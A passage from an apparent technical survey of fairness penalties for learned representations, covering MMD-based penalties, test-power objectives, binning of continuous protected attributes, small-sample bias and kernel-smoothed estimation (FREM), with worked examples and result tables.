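Unbiased estimates from tiny groups are still very noisy, so it helps to include more people from the smaller group in each batch. In the earlier example of normal distributions with σ = 1, a batch with 90 people from one group and 10 from the other would give a bias of 0.047 if self-pairs were included. That is as large as the true MMD² between groups whose means are half a standard deviation apart. With 50 people from each group, the bias would be 0.017. Sampling the groups equally does not distort MMD, which does not depend on their relative sizes, but the developer has to reweight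 the prediction error if it is to reflect the real population.

Recent work combines balanced sampling with other penalties. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a synthetic data generator trained on batches with equal group representation, and *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tests batch balancing with several penalties on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. *MIFair* (2026), whose penalty is based on mutual information, requires large batches with representative samples from every subgroup. But balancing can't create new information. If the training data contain only 30 people from a group, balanced batches will repeat those 30 people.

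### Minimising the power of a test

The size of MMD² is hard to interpret because it depends on σ and on how spread out the representations are. In MMD-B-Fair, Deka and Sutherland instead penalise the power of a two-sample test, which has a fixed scale because it is the probability that the test would detect a difference between the groups.

An MMD test on m people per group reports a difference when the estimate exceeds a threshold c/m. For large samples, its power is approximately

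Φ((MMD² − c/m) / √V),

where V is the variance of the estimate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Earlier researchers had trained kernels to maximise this power. They could leave out the threshold and maximise MMD²/√V, because the threshold matters little once a test detects differences reliably. Minimising power requires keeping the threshold, because without it the formula gives a power of Φ(0) = 0.5 when MMD is zero. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should then report a difference only 5% of the time.

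The threshold is also awkward to estimate, because it changes as the representation changes. The standard method shuffles the group labels many times and recomputes the MMD each time, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix–vector multiplications. When Deka and Sutherland tried this, training rarely pushed the power much below 0.5, because the threshold and the MMD were estimated from the same people, which made the estimates strongly dependent. Estimating them from separate people helped, but halved the effective batch size.

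Their solution was to minimise the power of a different test. A block test divides the sample into b blocks of B people, estimates MMD² in each block and averages the results. The average of many independent estimates is approximately normal, so the threshold becomes a known constant. With a 5% false-alarm rate the power is approximately

Φ(√b × MMD²/√V_B − 1.645),

where V_B is the variance within one block. This equals 0.05 when MMD is zero. Training doesn't need to divide the batch into blocks, because the formula only needs estimates of MMD² and V_B.

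The full objective lowers the power of a test between protected groups, raises the power of a test between people with different labels, and includes an ordinary classification loss. When Deka and Sutherland replaced the first term with a normalised MMD, the new term overwhelmed the classification loss. The representations were perfectly fair, but the classifier did no better than chance. Power can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can dominate the other terms. A smaller λ might have helped the MMD version, so this result doesn't show that power is always the better penalty.

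A second version of the method compares protected groups separately within each label, which targets equalised odds. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, this version beat four other methods. However, gender and income were strongly related in the training data and unrelated in the test data, so the comparison partly measures how well each method handles that change. On COMPAS and the Heritage Health data, both versions of MMD-B-Fair did about as well as sIPM, which uses a different integral probability metric.

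Deka and Sutherland also trained new classifiers to predict the protected attribute. For both versions of their method, the classifiers did no better than always guessing the larger group. For two competing methods, LAFTR and FCRL, the classifiers were right 100% of the time, even when training had used a strong fairness penalty. An MMD test with a trained kernel was much more sensitive than a classifier. It can detect a difference between two groups as a whole even when most individuals can't be matched to their group.

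### Social networks and larger numbers of groups

Recent methods often combine MMD with other tools. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) applies it to graph neural networks, which can amplify differences between groups because they build each person's representation partly from those of their neighbours in a network. It reduces the influence of neighbours from a different group, penalises the MMD between the groups' representations, and uses a form of Wasserstein distance to match the groups' predictions. It computes the penalties on 500 sampled people per group.

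Park and Lim tested the method on data about basketball players, German credit records and two samples of users from the Slovak social network Pokec. The table shows the effect of removing only the MMD penalty. The gap is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions.

| Dataset | Squared error without MMD | Squared error with MMD | Gap without MMD | Gap with MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
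| Pokec-z | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.0112 | 0.0055 |
| Pokec-n | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 |
| NBA | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0561 | 0.0070 |
| German | 0.807 | 0.699 | 0.0524 | 0.0217 |

The penalty at least halved the gap on every dataset. It also reduced the error, which is unusual for a fairness penalty. The full method did less well on the difference between the groups' mean predictions, which was 0.142 on the German data, compared with 0.001 for a simpler network trained to match group means. However, the simpler network's squared error was 1.049.

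Many groups make MMD expensive, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of groups. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, avoids this by comparing each group with the barycentre, an equal mixture of all the groups. If μ_a is the mean embedding of group a, μ̄ is the average of these embeddings and there are K groups, then

Σ_a Σ_b ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² = 2K Σ_a ‖μ_a − μ̄‖².

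For example, suppose three groups have embeddings at 0, 1 and 5 on a line. The squared distances between them, counting each pair in both directions, add up to 84. The average embedding is 2, the squared distances from it add up to 14, and 2 × 3 × 14 = 84. The identity holds only for squared distances. Without the squares, the two sides would be 20 and 36.

So K comparisons replace the K(K − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair of groups. Chikahara also uses random Fourier features, so that computing time grows in proportion to the number of people as well as the number of groups. For several groups, Louizos and colleagues compared each group with the whole population. This reference differs slightly from the barycentre because larger groups count for more in it.

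Chikahara applies the penalty to predictions, aiming for a distribution that would stay the same if one could intervene to change people's protected attributes. Groups may differ for reasons that such an intervention would not affect, so the method weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their attribute given certain background variables. For example, if only 10% of applicants from some region are women, each woman from there gets a weight of 10. The right choice of variables depends on causal relationships that are only partly known, so the method considers several possible sets and penalises the worst case.

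On Adult, with gender and race as protected attributes, the method scored 0.829 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people, and 0.014 on unfairness. An unconstrained model had a higher AUC, 0.874, but also higher unfairness, 0.030. The method closest to it on unfairness scored 0.015, with an AUC of 0.812. That difference in unfairness is much smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was clearer on the German credit data, at 0.065 against 0.082.

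### Estimates from a trained encoder

An unbiased estimate of MMD² is correct on average for an encoder chosen in advance. But training selects an encoder partly for its low penalty on the training data. Some of that low value may be luck, just as a model's error is usually lower on its training data than on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* studies this gap between training data and new data for fairness measures.

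Ni and Huo address the problem with a bound that holds for every encoder in a class at once, and so also for whichever one training selects. For the unbiased estimate of the energy distance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, no encoder in the class has an error larger than

c₁ √(log(2/δ)/(m + n)) + c₂ G/(m + n).

G is the Gaussian complexity of the class, which measures how closely its encoders can fit random noise on the sample. For simple classes such as linear projections of bounded data, G grows only as the square root of the sample size, so the whole bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The result also covers neural networks, but their complexity can be much larger, in which case more data is needed to make the bound small.

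The bound's constants are large. If the penalty acts on scores between 0 and 1, with 16,000 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is about 0.17, while the energy distance between such scores cannot exceed 2. If one group makes up 10% of the same 32,000 people, the first term rises to about 0.86, because c₁ is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the part of the bound that depends on the encoder's complexity also grows as σ shrinks.

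The theorem therefore shows that minimising the estimated penalty works with enough data, but it gives little assurance about a particular trained model. A developer can get a much tighter estimate by computing MMD² on people who were not in the training data. The encoder does not depend on those people, so the ordinary unbiased estimate applies.

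## Binning a continuous attribute, and why more bins stop helping

Penalties designed for groups can handle a continuous attribute if the developer divides it into intervals, called bins, and treats each bin as a group. This needs no new theory, and code that computes MMD between groups will run unchanged.

Kong and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind against FREM. It cuts the attribute at its quantiles into J bins b₁, …, b_J, so that each bin holds about the same number of people. The penalty is

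Σⱼ MMD(distribution of Z for S in bⱼ, distribution of Z for everyone).

This penalty uses the MMD itself, whereas most penalties for two groups square it. With two equal bins, the whole population lies halfway between them, so each bin's distance from the population is half the distance between the bins. These two distances add up to the ordinary MMD between the two groups.

The penalty is a sum over bins, not an average, so it grows with J even if each bin's distance from the population stays the same. If every bin is 0.1 away from the population, the penalty is 0.2 with two bins and 1.0 with ten. A developer who adds bins without lowering λ also puts more weight on fairness. Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids this problem because each curve covers many values of λ.

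### Where to cut

Suppose a developer splits age into two groups at 40. The penalty puts a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different groups, but it doesn't distinguish a 41-year-old from a 65-year-old. Moving the cut to 42 would put the 39-year-old and the 41-year-old in the same group. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to measuring GDP with bins, because a tiny change in someone's attribute can move them to another group. In their simulations, the error of the binned GDP estimate was highly sensitive to bin width.

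Quantile bins contain equal numbers of people but can have very different widths. With ten bins, the oldest tenth of the population shares one, which in a sample of working adults might run from the late fifties to 90. Equal-width bins can hold very different numbers of people. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) divided the people in the Adult dataset into eight ten-year age groups. The largest, ages 26 to 35, held 27% of the test set, and the oldest held 0.1%, or about 15 people.

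Another option is to let the data choose the cuts. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, look for the cuts that maximise

Σₖ pₖ (rₖ − r)²,

where pₖ is the share of people in group k, rₖ is the group's rate of positive outcomes and r is the overall rate. This is the variance in outcome rates between groups. The total variance across the attribute is fixed, so maximising the part between groups also minimises the part hidden inside them. Their algorithm tries every combination of cut points on a grid, but the user has to choose the number of groups.

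They tested the method on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, with skin tone as the protected attribute. The model predicted the label "attractive", which they acknowledge is biased and chose only as an illustration. They compared the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin tone, with six groups chosen by their own method. They then used each set of groups to correct the model by adjusting its scores until the groups had similar score distributions.

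The HGR coefficient, the highest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce, measured the remaining dependence on skin tone. The coefficient fell from 0.126 to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick groups and to 0.039 with the chosen groups, while accuracy was almost the same (78.2% and 78.1%).

A poor choice of cuts can also hide a disadvantaged group. Shilova and colleagues described skin tone by both lightness and hue. With a standard division into four groups, one group's rate of "attractive" predictions was close to average. After their method moved the boundaries, the rate for the group in the same corner of the colour space was about 20 percentage points below average.

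These cuts are less suitable for a penalty on representations. They depend on the rates of one outcome, but a representation may differ by age in ways that do not affect that outcome. The encoder also changes during training, so cuts that suit the unpenalised model may not suit the final one.

*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) bins an ordinary input, such as income, rather than a protected attribute. Every bin must have the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. If half the people in the dataset are women, half the people in each income bin must be women. Among the binnings that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest difference in size between the largest and smallest bins.

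Such cuts do not always exist. On the German credit data, with gender as the grouping, no exact solution existed in about a third of cases, and in nearly 60% with more bins. Letting each bin's gender mix differ from the overall mix by up to three percentage points always gave a solution, usually with bins of nearly equal size. But the method needs predefined groups, so it can bin age as an input when gender is the protected attribute, but not when age itself is protected.

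### The plateau

Kong and colleagues first split the attribute into two bins and tested MMD, sIPM and LAFTR. LAFTR trains an adversary, a second network that tries to tell the groups apart. On the Adult dataset, the GDP gap stopped falling at a certain level for all three methods, however strong the penalty.

They then increased the number of bins, using only MMD. The other two methods would have needed a separate adversary for each bin, which is slow and unstable. More bins improved the trade-off between accuracy and GDP only up to about 10 bins on Adult and 3 on Communities and Crime.

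FREM still had a better trade-off than the binned penalty with any number of bins, so the binned penalty stopped improving before it reached the best possible result. On Communities and Crime, though, the test set is too small to show a slight improvement beyond three bins.

Kong and colleagues conclude that smoothing is necessary, but they do not work out why extra bins stop helping. A possible explanation is that the binned penalty does not measure differences within bins, and its estimate becomes noisier as the bins get smaller. They derive neither property, but both follow from the definition of MMD.

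### Dependence inside the bins

The calculation is simplest with squared MMD. Let μ_s be the mean embedding of people with attribute value s, μⱼ that of people in bin j, and μ that of the whole population. The total dependence of the representation on the attribute is E‖μ_S − μ‖², the average squared MMD between people with the same attribute value and the whole population.

For a person in bin j, this distance splits into two steps:

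μ_S − μ = (μ_S − μⱼ) + (μⱼ − μ).

Squaring gives the two squared lengths plus twice the inner product of the steps. Within a bin, μⱼ − μ is constant and μ_S − μⱼ averages to zero, so the inner product averages to zero too. If pⱼ is the share of people in bin j, then

E‖μ_S − μ‖² = Σⱼ pⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² + Σⱼ pⱼ E[‖μ_S − μⱼ‖² | S in bⱼ].

The first sum is the dependence between bins, and the second is the dependence within them. A binned penalty contains only the first sum, so an encoder can reduce the penalty to zero without changing the dependence within bins.

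For example, suppose four ages are equally common and the representation is a single number, which the prediction head uses as its score.

| Age | Bin | Representation and score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | under 40 | 0.1 |
| 35 | under 40 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 40 or over | 0.5 |
| 70 | 40 or over | 0.1 |

In each bin, half the people have a prediction of 0.1 and half have 0.5. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero and increasing λ has no effect. But the overall mean is 0.3 and the prediction at every age differs from it by 0.2, so the GDP gap is 0.2. This pattern is realistic for Adult, because high incomes are most common in middle age.

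Four bins would reveal all the differences in this example. More generally, without sampling noise, splitting a bin never reduces the dependence that the penalty measures, but the gains shrink quickly. Suppose the attribute is uniformly distributed and μ_s changes linearly with s. The dependence inside a bin is then proportional to the square of its width, so J equal bins miss 1/J² of the total. Two bins miss 25%, three miss 11% and ten miss 1%.

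These percentages describe an encoder that has not yet responded to the penalty. Training removes the dependence between bins, so the share within bins can grow. But dependence within bins is harder to keep when the bins are narrower. With ten age bins, the representation would have to change considerably within a few years of age and still have the same distribution in every bin. Inputs such as occupation and education do not usually change that sharply with age.

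Kong and colleagues' penalty uses MMD without the square, so the two parts no longer add up exactly to the total. But the distance from μ to a bin's average embedding is still at most the average distance from μ to the embeddings inside that bin. Without sampling noise, the average MMD over equal bins therefore can't exceed the EIPM, which averages the distance over every value of the attribute.

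### Noise that grows with the number of bins

A training batch contains a limited number of people, so more bins leave fewer people in each. Suppose the representation is independent of the attribute, so the true penalty is zero. Let c be the expected similarity of two different people, as before. With a Gaussian kernel, one person's embedding has an expected squared distance of V = 1 − c, the kernel variance, from the population's mean embedding.

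If a batch has n people and bin j has nⱼ of them, the average embedding in the bin is an expected squared distance of V/nⱼ from the population's, and the batch average is V/n from it. The people in the bin are also part of the batch, so the two averages share some of their error. The expected squared distance between them is V/nⱼ − V/n. Weighting each bin by its share of the batch, nⱼ/n, and adding up gives

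Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(V/nⱼ − V/n) = (J − 1)V/n.

This is the small-sample bias from the two-group case, extended to J bins. It holds for bins of any size, provided none is empty. The next table applies it to the batch sizes in Kong and colleagues' experiments (1,024 on Adult and 200 on Communities and Crime). The second column repeats the 1/J² calculation.

| Bins | Dependence missed inside bins | Noise on Adult | Noise on Communities and Crime |
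|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.001 V | 0.005 V |
| 3 | 11% | 0.002 V | 0.010 V |
| 5 | 4% | 0.004 V | 0.020 V |
| 10 | 1% | 0.009 V | 0.045 V |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.019 V | 0.095 V |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.048 V | 0.245 V |

On Adult, going from 10 bins to 20 recovers less than 1% of the original dependence but doubles the noise.

Omitting the self-pairs removes this bias, but the random error remains, and its standard deviation grows in proportion to √(J − 1). If the representation is a single normal variable with standard deviation 1, and σ = 1, then V is 0.423. With ten bins and a batch of 1,024, self-pairs add 0.0037 on average. The random error has a standard deviation of about 0.0011, whether or not the self-pairs are included.

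The same effect distorts audits of finished models. Lum and colleagues show that when an auditor measures the variance of a model's performance across groups, the expected result is the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every group and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If the auditor divides them into 10 equal groups, the measured accuracies will typically have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. With 100 groups, the standard deviation rises to about 5.7 points, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them.

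In Lum and colleagues' simulations, all six measures they tested overstated the differences between groups, and the overstatement grew with the number of equal-sized groups. They correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. The uncorrected analysis showed a clear difference in true positive rates among the eight age groups in the Adult dataset, but after the correction the data were consistent with no difference.

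### A simulation with a known answer

It's hard to check the noise formula on a trained model, because nobody knows the true distance between the distributions. Kong and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true value can be calculated. It uses three normally distributed variables with variance 1: the attribute S, an input X₁ that has a correlation of 0.4 with S, and an input X₂ that is independent of both. The representation is

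Z = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1.

Z is therefore also normal with variance 1, and its correlation with S is 0.4w₁. Z is also normal at each value of S, so the MMD between that distribution and the overall distribution of Z has a formula. Averaging this MMD over 100,000 random values of S gives the true EIPM. Their formulas correspond to σ = 1.

Each simulation run drew 100 people, divided them into quantile bins and averaged the MMD between each bin and the whole sample. There were 100 runs for each of three choices of w₁. The table shows the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true EIPM.

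| Correlation of Z with S | 2 bins | 3 bins | 4 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.0116 | 0.0366 | 0.0562 |
| 0.28 | 0.0044 | 0.0270 | 0.0385 |
| 0.36 | 0.0059 | 0.0249 | 0.0341 |

In the first row the true EIPM is about 0.064, so with four bins the average estimate is nearly twice the correct value.

Kong and colleagues point out that one might expect the opposite, with more bins giving less bias and more variance. They suggest that the increase occurs partly because the EIPM is a non-linear function of the conditional distributions.

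This upward bias requires both a limited sample and a non-linear measure. With unlimited data, the binned average can't exceed the true EIPM. If the measure were linear, random errors in opposite directions would cancel over many repetitions. But a distance can't be negative, so when the true distance is zero, an error in any direction increases the estimate. The size of the errors depends on the number of people per bin, which falls from 50 to 33 to 25 in this simulation.

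The noise formula gives about the right amount of bias. With V = 0.423 and n = 100, the expected squared noise is 0.0042, 0.0085 and 0.0127 for two, three and four bins. Adding this to the true squared distances and allowing for the square root gives biases of roughly 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in the first row. The reported values are 0.012, 0.037 and 0.056, each with a standard error of about 0.003. The bias is smaller in the other two rows because the estimate is roughly √(d² + noise), where d is the true distance, and the same noise changes the square root less when d is large.

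A second set of simulations is a better test because it varies the sample size and the number of dimensions. The table covers the case in which the representation has ten dimensions, V is 0.598 and the true EIPM is about 0.050. The predicted bias is the average of √(d² + (J − 1)V/n) over the bins, minus the true EIPM. The reported error is the root mean squared error, which includes random variation as well as bias.

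| People | Bins | Predicted bias | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 4 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Small-sample bias accounts for nearly all of the error in this case. But adding bins does not always make the estimate worse. When the representation was a single number, three bins did at least as well as two or four at every sample size.

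### Which effect limits trained models

Dependence inside the bins is the more likely reason the GDP gap on Adult stopped falling with two bins. Each bin has about 512 people per batch, so there is little noise. The gap also stopped falling with LAFTR and sIPM, which measure the difference between groups in other ways but use the same two bins.

With more bins, noise becomes a more plausible reason that adding bins stops helping. The value of (J − 1)/n is 9/1,024 ≈ 0.009 for 10 bins on Adult and 2/200 = 0.010 for 3 bins on Communities and Crime. Extra bins therefore stopped helping at almost the same noise level on both datasets, despite the different numbers of bins. This could be a coincidence, since there are only two datasets and the number of bins at which improvement stopped is approximate.

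If V is 0.423, as in the one-number example, the typical noise in each bin's MMD is about 0.06 at both of these points. This noise could harm training once a bin's true distance from the population is well below 0.06, because the bin's gradient then depends mostly on which people happen to be in the batch. The resulting gradient errors partly cancel over training, which took roughly 6,400 steps on Adult and 1,800 on Communities and Crime.

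The small-sample bias doesn't cancel and, as with two groups, it pulls everyone's representations together, which can discard information needed for prediction. Kong and colleagues don't specify whether their binned penalty included self-pairs during training. It probably did, because the penalty uses MMD rather than squared MMD, and the estimate of squared MMD without self-pairs is sometimes negative, so it doesn't always have a real square root.

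If noise is the limit, larger batches would allow more bins, but perhaps not many more. The missed dependence shrinks as 1/J² and the noise grows as J/n, so their sum is smallest when J is proportional to the cube root of n. Eight times as much data would therefore justify only twice as many bins. Jiang and colleagues prove that the best number of bins also grows as the cube root of the sample size when estimating GDP with bins of equal width. The best number falls as training succeeds, because there is less dependence left to find but the noise remains.

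No experiment isolates the cause of the plateau in trained models. Kong and colleagues varied the number of bins but kept the batch size fixed for each dataset. Repeating the experiment on Communities and Crime with all 1,794 training communities in every batch would test whether batch noise is the cause. If extra bins stop helping once (J − 1)/n reaches about 0.01, the plateau should move from 3 bins to about 19. If it stayed at 3, batch noise would not be the explanation.

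## Replacing bins with kernel smoothing over the attribute

Kernel smoothing removes the cut points. It estimates the distribution of Z at one person's age from everyone else in the sample, giving more weight to people closer in age. FREM compares this weighted sample with the unweighted one, repeats this for every person, and uses the average difference as its fairness penalty.

### The EIPM

The quantity that FREM estimates is the expectation of integral probability metrics, or EIPM, which Kong and colleagues define as

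EIPM = E_S [ IPM(distribution of Z at S, distribution of Z in the whole population) ].

For each value of the attribute, such as an age, the critic is the function whose average differs most between people with that value and the whole population. The critic can be a different function at each age. The EIPM averages these gaps over the population, so common ages count for more than rare ones.

If the critic's only function is the current prediction head, the EIPM equals the GDP gap of Jiang and colleagues. A larger class of functions covers many possible heads at once.

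With MMD as the distance, the definition becomes

EIPM = E ‖μ_S − μ‖,

where μ_s is the mean embedding of people with attribute value s and μ is that of the whole population. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) defines a more general version of the distance inside the average, the maximum conditional mean discrepancy. It is the MMD between any two conditional distributions at a given value. In the EIPM, one of the two distributions is the same at every value.

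### Estimating it from a sample

For a sample of n people, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Pick a person i and give every other person j the weight K(Sᵢ, Sⱼ), which is large when their attribute values are close.
2. Divide these weights by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results wᵢⱼ.
3. Treat the other people's representations, with these weights, as a sample from the distribution of Z at person i's attribute value.
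4. Compute the MMD between this weighted sample and the same n − 1 people with equal weights of 1/(n − 1).
5. Repeat for every person and average the n distances.

For example, suppose person i is 34 and the other people in the sample are 30, 50, 52 and 70. The table shows their weights for two values of the smoothing width γ.

| Age | Weight, γ = 5 years | Weight, γ = 15 years | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
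| 30 | 0.990 | 0.465 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.273 | 0.25 |
| 52 | 0.002 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.25 |

With γ = 5, the 30-year-old gets about 0.99 of the weight, so the estimated distribution at age 34 is practically a single point. Because the weights always add up to 1, they don't show that only one person is nearby. With γ = 15, the estimate draws on more people, but about half the weight goes to people 16 or 18 years older.

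Kong and colleagues leave person i out of both samples because it simplifies their proofs. Including person i could also give them much of the weight, since everyone is closest in age to themselves. In the example, the 34-year-old would get 58% of the weight at γ = 5.

### The closed form

Both samples in step 4 contain the same people and differ only in their weights, so the MMD depends only on the differences between the weights. Let

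Aᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − 1/(n − 1) for j ≠ i, and Aᵢᵢ = 0.

The difference between the two mean embeddings is then Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ k(Zⱼ, ·), and its squared length is a double sum over pairs. Taking the square root and averaging over people gives Kong and colleagues' formula:

estimated EIPM = (1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼ Σₗ Aᵢⱼ Aᵢₗ k(Zⱼ, Zₗ) ).

Each row of A sums to zero. A positive entry means that person j gets more weight near person i's age than in the whole sample, and a negative entry means they get less. In the example, the 34-year-old's row is (0.74, −0.24, −0.25, −0.25) with γ = 5 and (0.22, 0.02, −0.02, −0.22) with γ = 15.

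If the 30-year-old's representation is 0, the 50- and 52-year-olds' are both 1, and the 70-year-old's is 2, then with σ = 1 the 34-year-old's distance is 0.71 for γ = 5 and 0.29 for γ = 15. The wider window makes the weighted sample more like the whole sample, so the distance falls even though no representation has changed. The 34-year-old's own representation affects the other four people's distances but not this one.

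Person i's term in the penalty pulls two people together if their entries in A have opposite signs and pushes them apart if the signs match. Summed over everyone, these terms generally pull people of very different ages together and push people of similar ages apart.

The formula still includes self-pairs, the terms with j = l, because it leaves out only person i. Smoothing therefore doesn't remove the small-sample bias.

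### What the penalty now constrains

A penalty with J bins imposes J conditions, one for each separate group. The smoothed penalty makes n comparisons, each centred on one person, and the windows around people of similar ages overlap. With γ = 5, in the window centred on a 39-year-old, a 41-year-old has 92% of the weight of another 39-year-old, and a 65-year-old has almost none. If the 41-year-old turns 42, that figure falls to 84%. With bins, a birthday that crosses a cut point moves the person into a different group.

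The n comparisons aren't independent conditions, because the windows around a 40-year-old and a 41-year-old contain nearly the same people with nearly the same weights.

Binning is almost a special case of this procedure. If K equals 1 for two people in the same bin and 0 otherwise, each person's weighted sample is the rest of their bin. But this penalty averages over people instead of summing over bins, so a value of λ that suits the binned penalty won't suit this one.

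Smoothing detects the pattern that two bins missed in the earlier example, where four equally common ages (25, 35, 50 and 70) had scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The next table shows the average difference between the local mean score and the overall mean, assuming many people at each age.

| Method | Average difference it detects |
|---|---|
| Exact ages | 0.20 |
| Smoothing, γ = 5 years | 0.18 |
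| Smoothing, γ = 15 years | 0.05 |
| Two bins, cut at 40 | 0 |

A wide smoothing kernel also misses most of the pattern, because the weighted sample at age s mixes the distributions at nearby ages. Differences that cancel in the mixture do not contribute to the penalty.

Suppose ages are evenly spread and the mean embedding μ_s oscillates with age, with a period of T years. Away from the youngest and oldest ages, Gaussian smoothing multiplies the amplitude by exp(−2π²γ²/T²). With γ = 5, about 73% of the amplitude remains for a 40-year period, 29% for a 20-year period, and less than 1% for a 10-year period. An encoder could therefore treat people in their early thirties very differently from people in their late thirties, and repeat this pattern in each decade, with almost no increase in the penalty. As with narrow bins, the encoder could do this only if its inputs changed sharply with age.

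### Smoothing the attribute but not the representation

The procedure spreads each person's influence over nearby ages but leaves their representation as a single point. Standard conditional density estimators also place a smoothing kernel on each representation, so they produce a density for Z at every age.

MMD depends only on averages of functions of Z, and a weighted average over the people in the sample estimates each of these directly, without a density estimate. A density estimate has to be accurate throughout the space of representations, which would take an enormous amount of data in 50 dimensions. Computing MMD from it also requires an integral over that space. Kong and colleagues prove that the error rate of their own estimate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions of Z.

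They also compared the two approaches in the second set of simulations described earlier, in which the true EIPM is known. The table gives the root mean squared error for a ten-dimensional representation with γ = 0.7, where the attribute has a standard deviation of 1 and the true EIPM is about 0.050.

| People | Smoothing S only | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 180 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
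| 300 | 0.006 | 0.048 |

Extra data doesn't help the density estimate at all, and its error is almost as large as the quantity it is estimating.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of dimension than it looks, because the density estimate also failed to improve with more people when the representation was a single number. With γ = 0.3, the density estimate's error was 0.038 for 100 people and 0.047 for 300, while the error from smoothing S alone fell from 0.039 to 0.020.

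One possible cause is that the density estimate used the same width for Z as for S. In the ten-dimensional case, each coordinate of Z has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a width of 0.7 smooths away most of the shape of its distribution. A density estimate with a separate width for Z might have done better. Kong and colleagues' estimate also depends on γ. With γ = 0.3, ten dimensions and 300 people, both methods had an error of 0.045.

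### Why the same weights fail for KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another common way to compare distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities at each point. Kong and colleagues show that it can't be combined with these weights. The weighted and unweighted samples occupy the same n − 1 points, with probabilities wᵢⱼ and 1/(n − 1), so the divergence between them is

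Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log((n − 1) wᵢⱼ).

The representations don't appear in this formula. In the example, the 34-year-old's divergence is 1.32 with γ = 5 and 0.24 with γ = 15 for every encoder that gives the four other people different representations. The divergence's gradient with respect to the encoder's weights is zero, so the penalty would not affect training.

KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence fail here because they compare probabilities point by point and ignore how far apart the points are. MMD works because the representation kernel k measures the similarity between different points.

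### Why MMD rather than another IPM

The Wasserstein distance and sIPM also account for how far apart the points are. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed sIPM for fair representations. The sIPM critic applies a sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z.

Neither has a formula for the critic's best function, so a computer has to search for it. Two groups require one search per training step. The EIPM needs a separate search for each person, because each person's weighted sample is different. On Adult, FREM uses batches of 1,024 people and roughly 6,400 steps, so training would need more than six million searches.

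MMD doesn't require a search for each person's best function. Person i's best function is proportional to Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ k(Zⱼ, ·), and the closed form gives its gap directly. Kong and colleagues chose MMD for this reason, and they don't claim that it or any other IPM is the best measure of fairness for representations.

### Training with FREM

Kong and colleagues start from a constrained problem: find the encoder and prediction head with the lowest prediction error among those whose estimated EIPM is at most some limit δ. They then turn the limit into a penalty and minimise

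prediction error + λ × estimated EIPM.

A training step is the same as for two groups, except for the part that computes the penalty:

1. Compute the matrix A from the batch's attribute values.
2. Compute the kernel matrix K_Z, whose entries are the similarities k(Zⱼ, Zₗ) between representations.
3. Combine A and K_Z into the estimated EIPM, using the closed form.

The matrix A depends only on the attribute values and γ, so it needs no gradient. All the weights come from people in the same batch, and n in the formulas is the batch size, so a larger dataset doesn't make the penalty on any single batch more precise.

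On two social-network datasets, training ran for 200 passes through the data in batches of 512 users, with σ = 1. Kong and colleagues rescaled the attribute to run from 0 to 1, so γ is a fraction of the whole range. For ages from 17 to 90, a γ of 0.1 is 7.3 years.

### Memory and computing time

Kong and colleagues publish PyTorch-style pseudo-code for the penalty. For each person i, it computes the product Aᵢⱼ Aᵢₗ for every pair of people j and l and stores the results in an n × n × n array. For a batch of 1,024, this array has about 1.07 billion entries and takes up 4.3 GB in 32-bit numbers. Multiplying it by the kernel matrix creates a second array of the same size.

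These arrays are unnecessary. The sum inside the square root for person i is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix

A K_Z Aᵀ.

To get only the diagonal, a developer can multiply A by K_Z, multiply the result entry by entry by A, and sum each row. This gives the same numbers, and the largest arrays are n × n.

| Batch size | One n × n × n array | One n × n array |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 MB | 0.16 MB |
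| 512 | 0.54 GB | 1 MB |
| 1,024 | 4.3 GB | 4.2 MB |
| 1,794 | 23 GB | 13 MB |

The last row is for the full Communities and Crime training set. With the smaller arrays, a developer could put the whole set in every batch.

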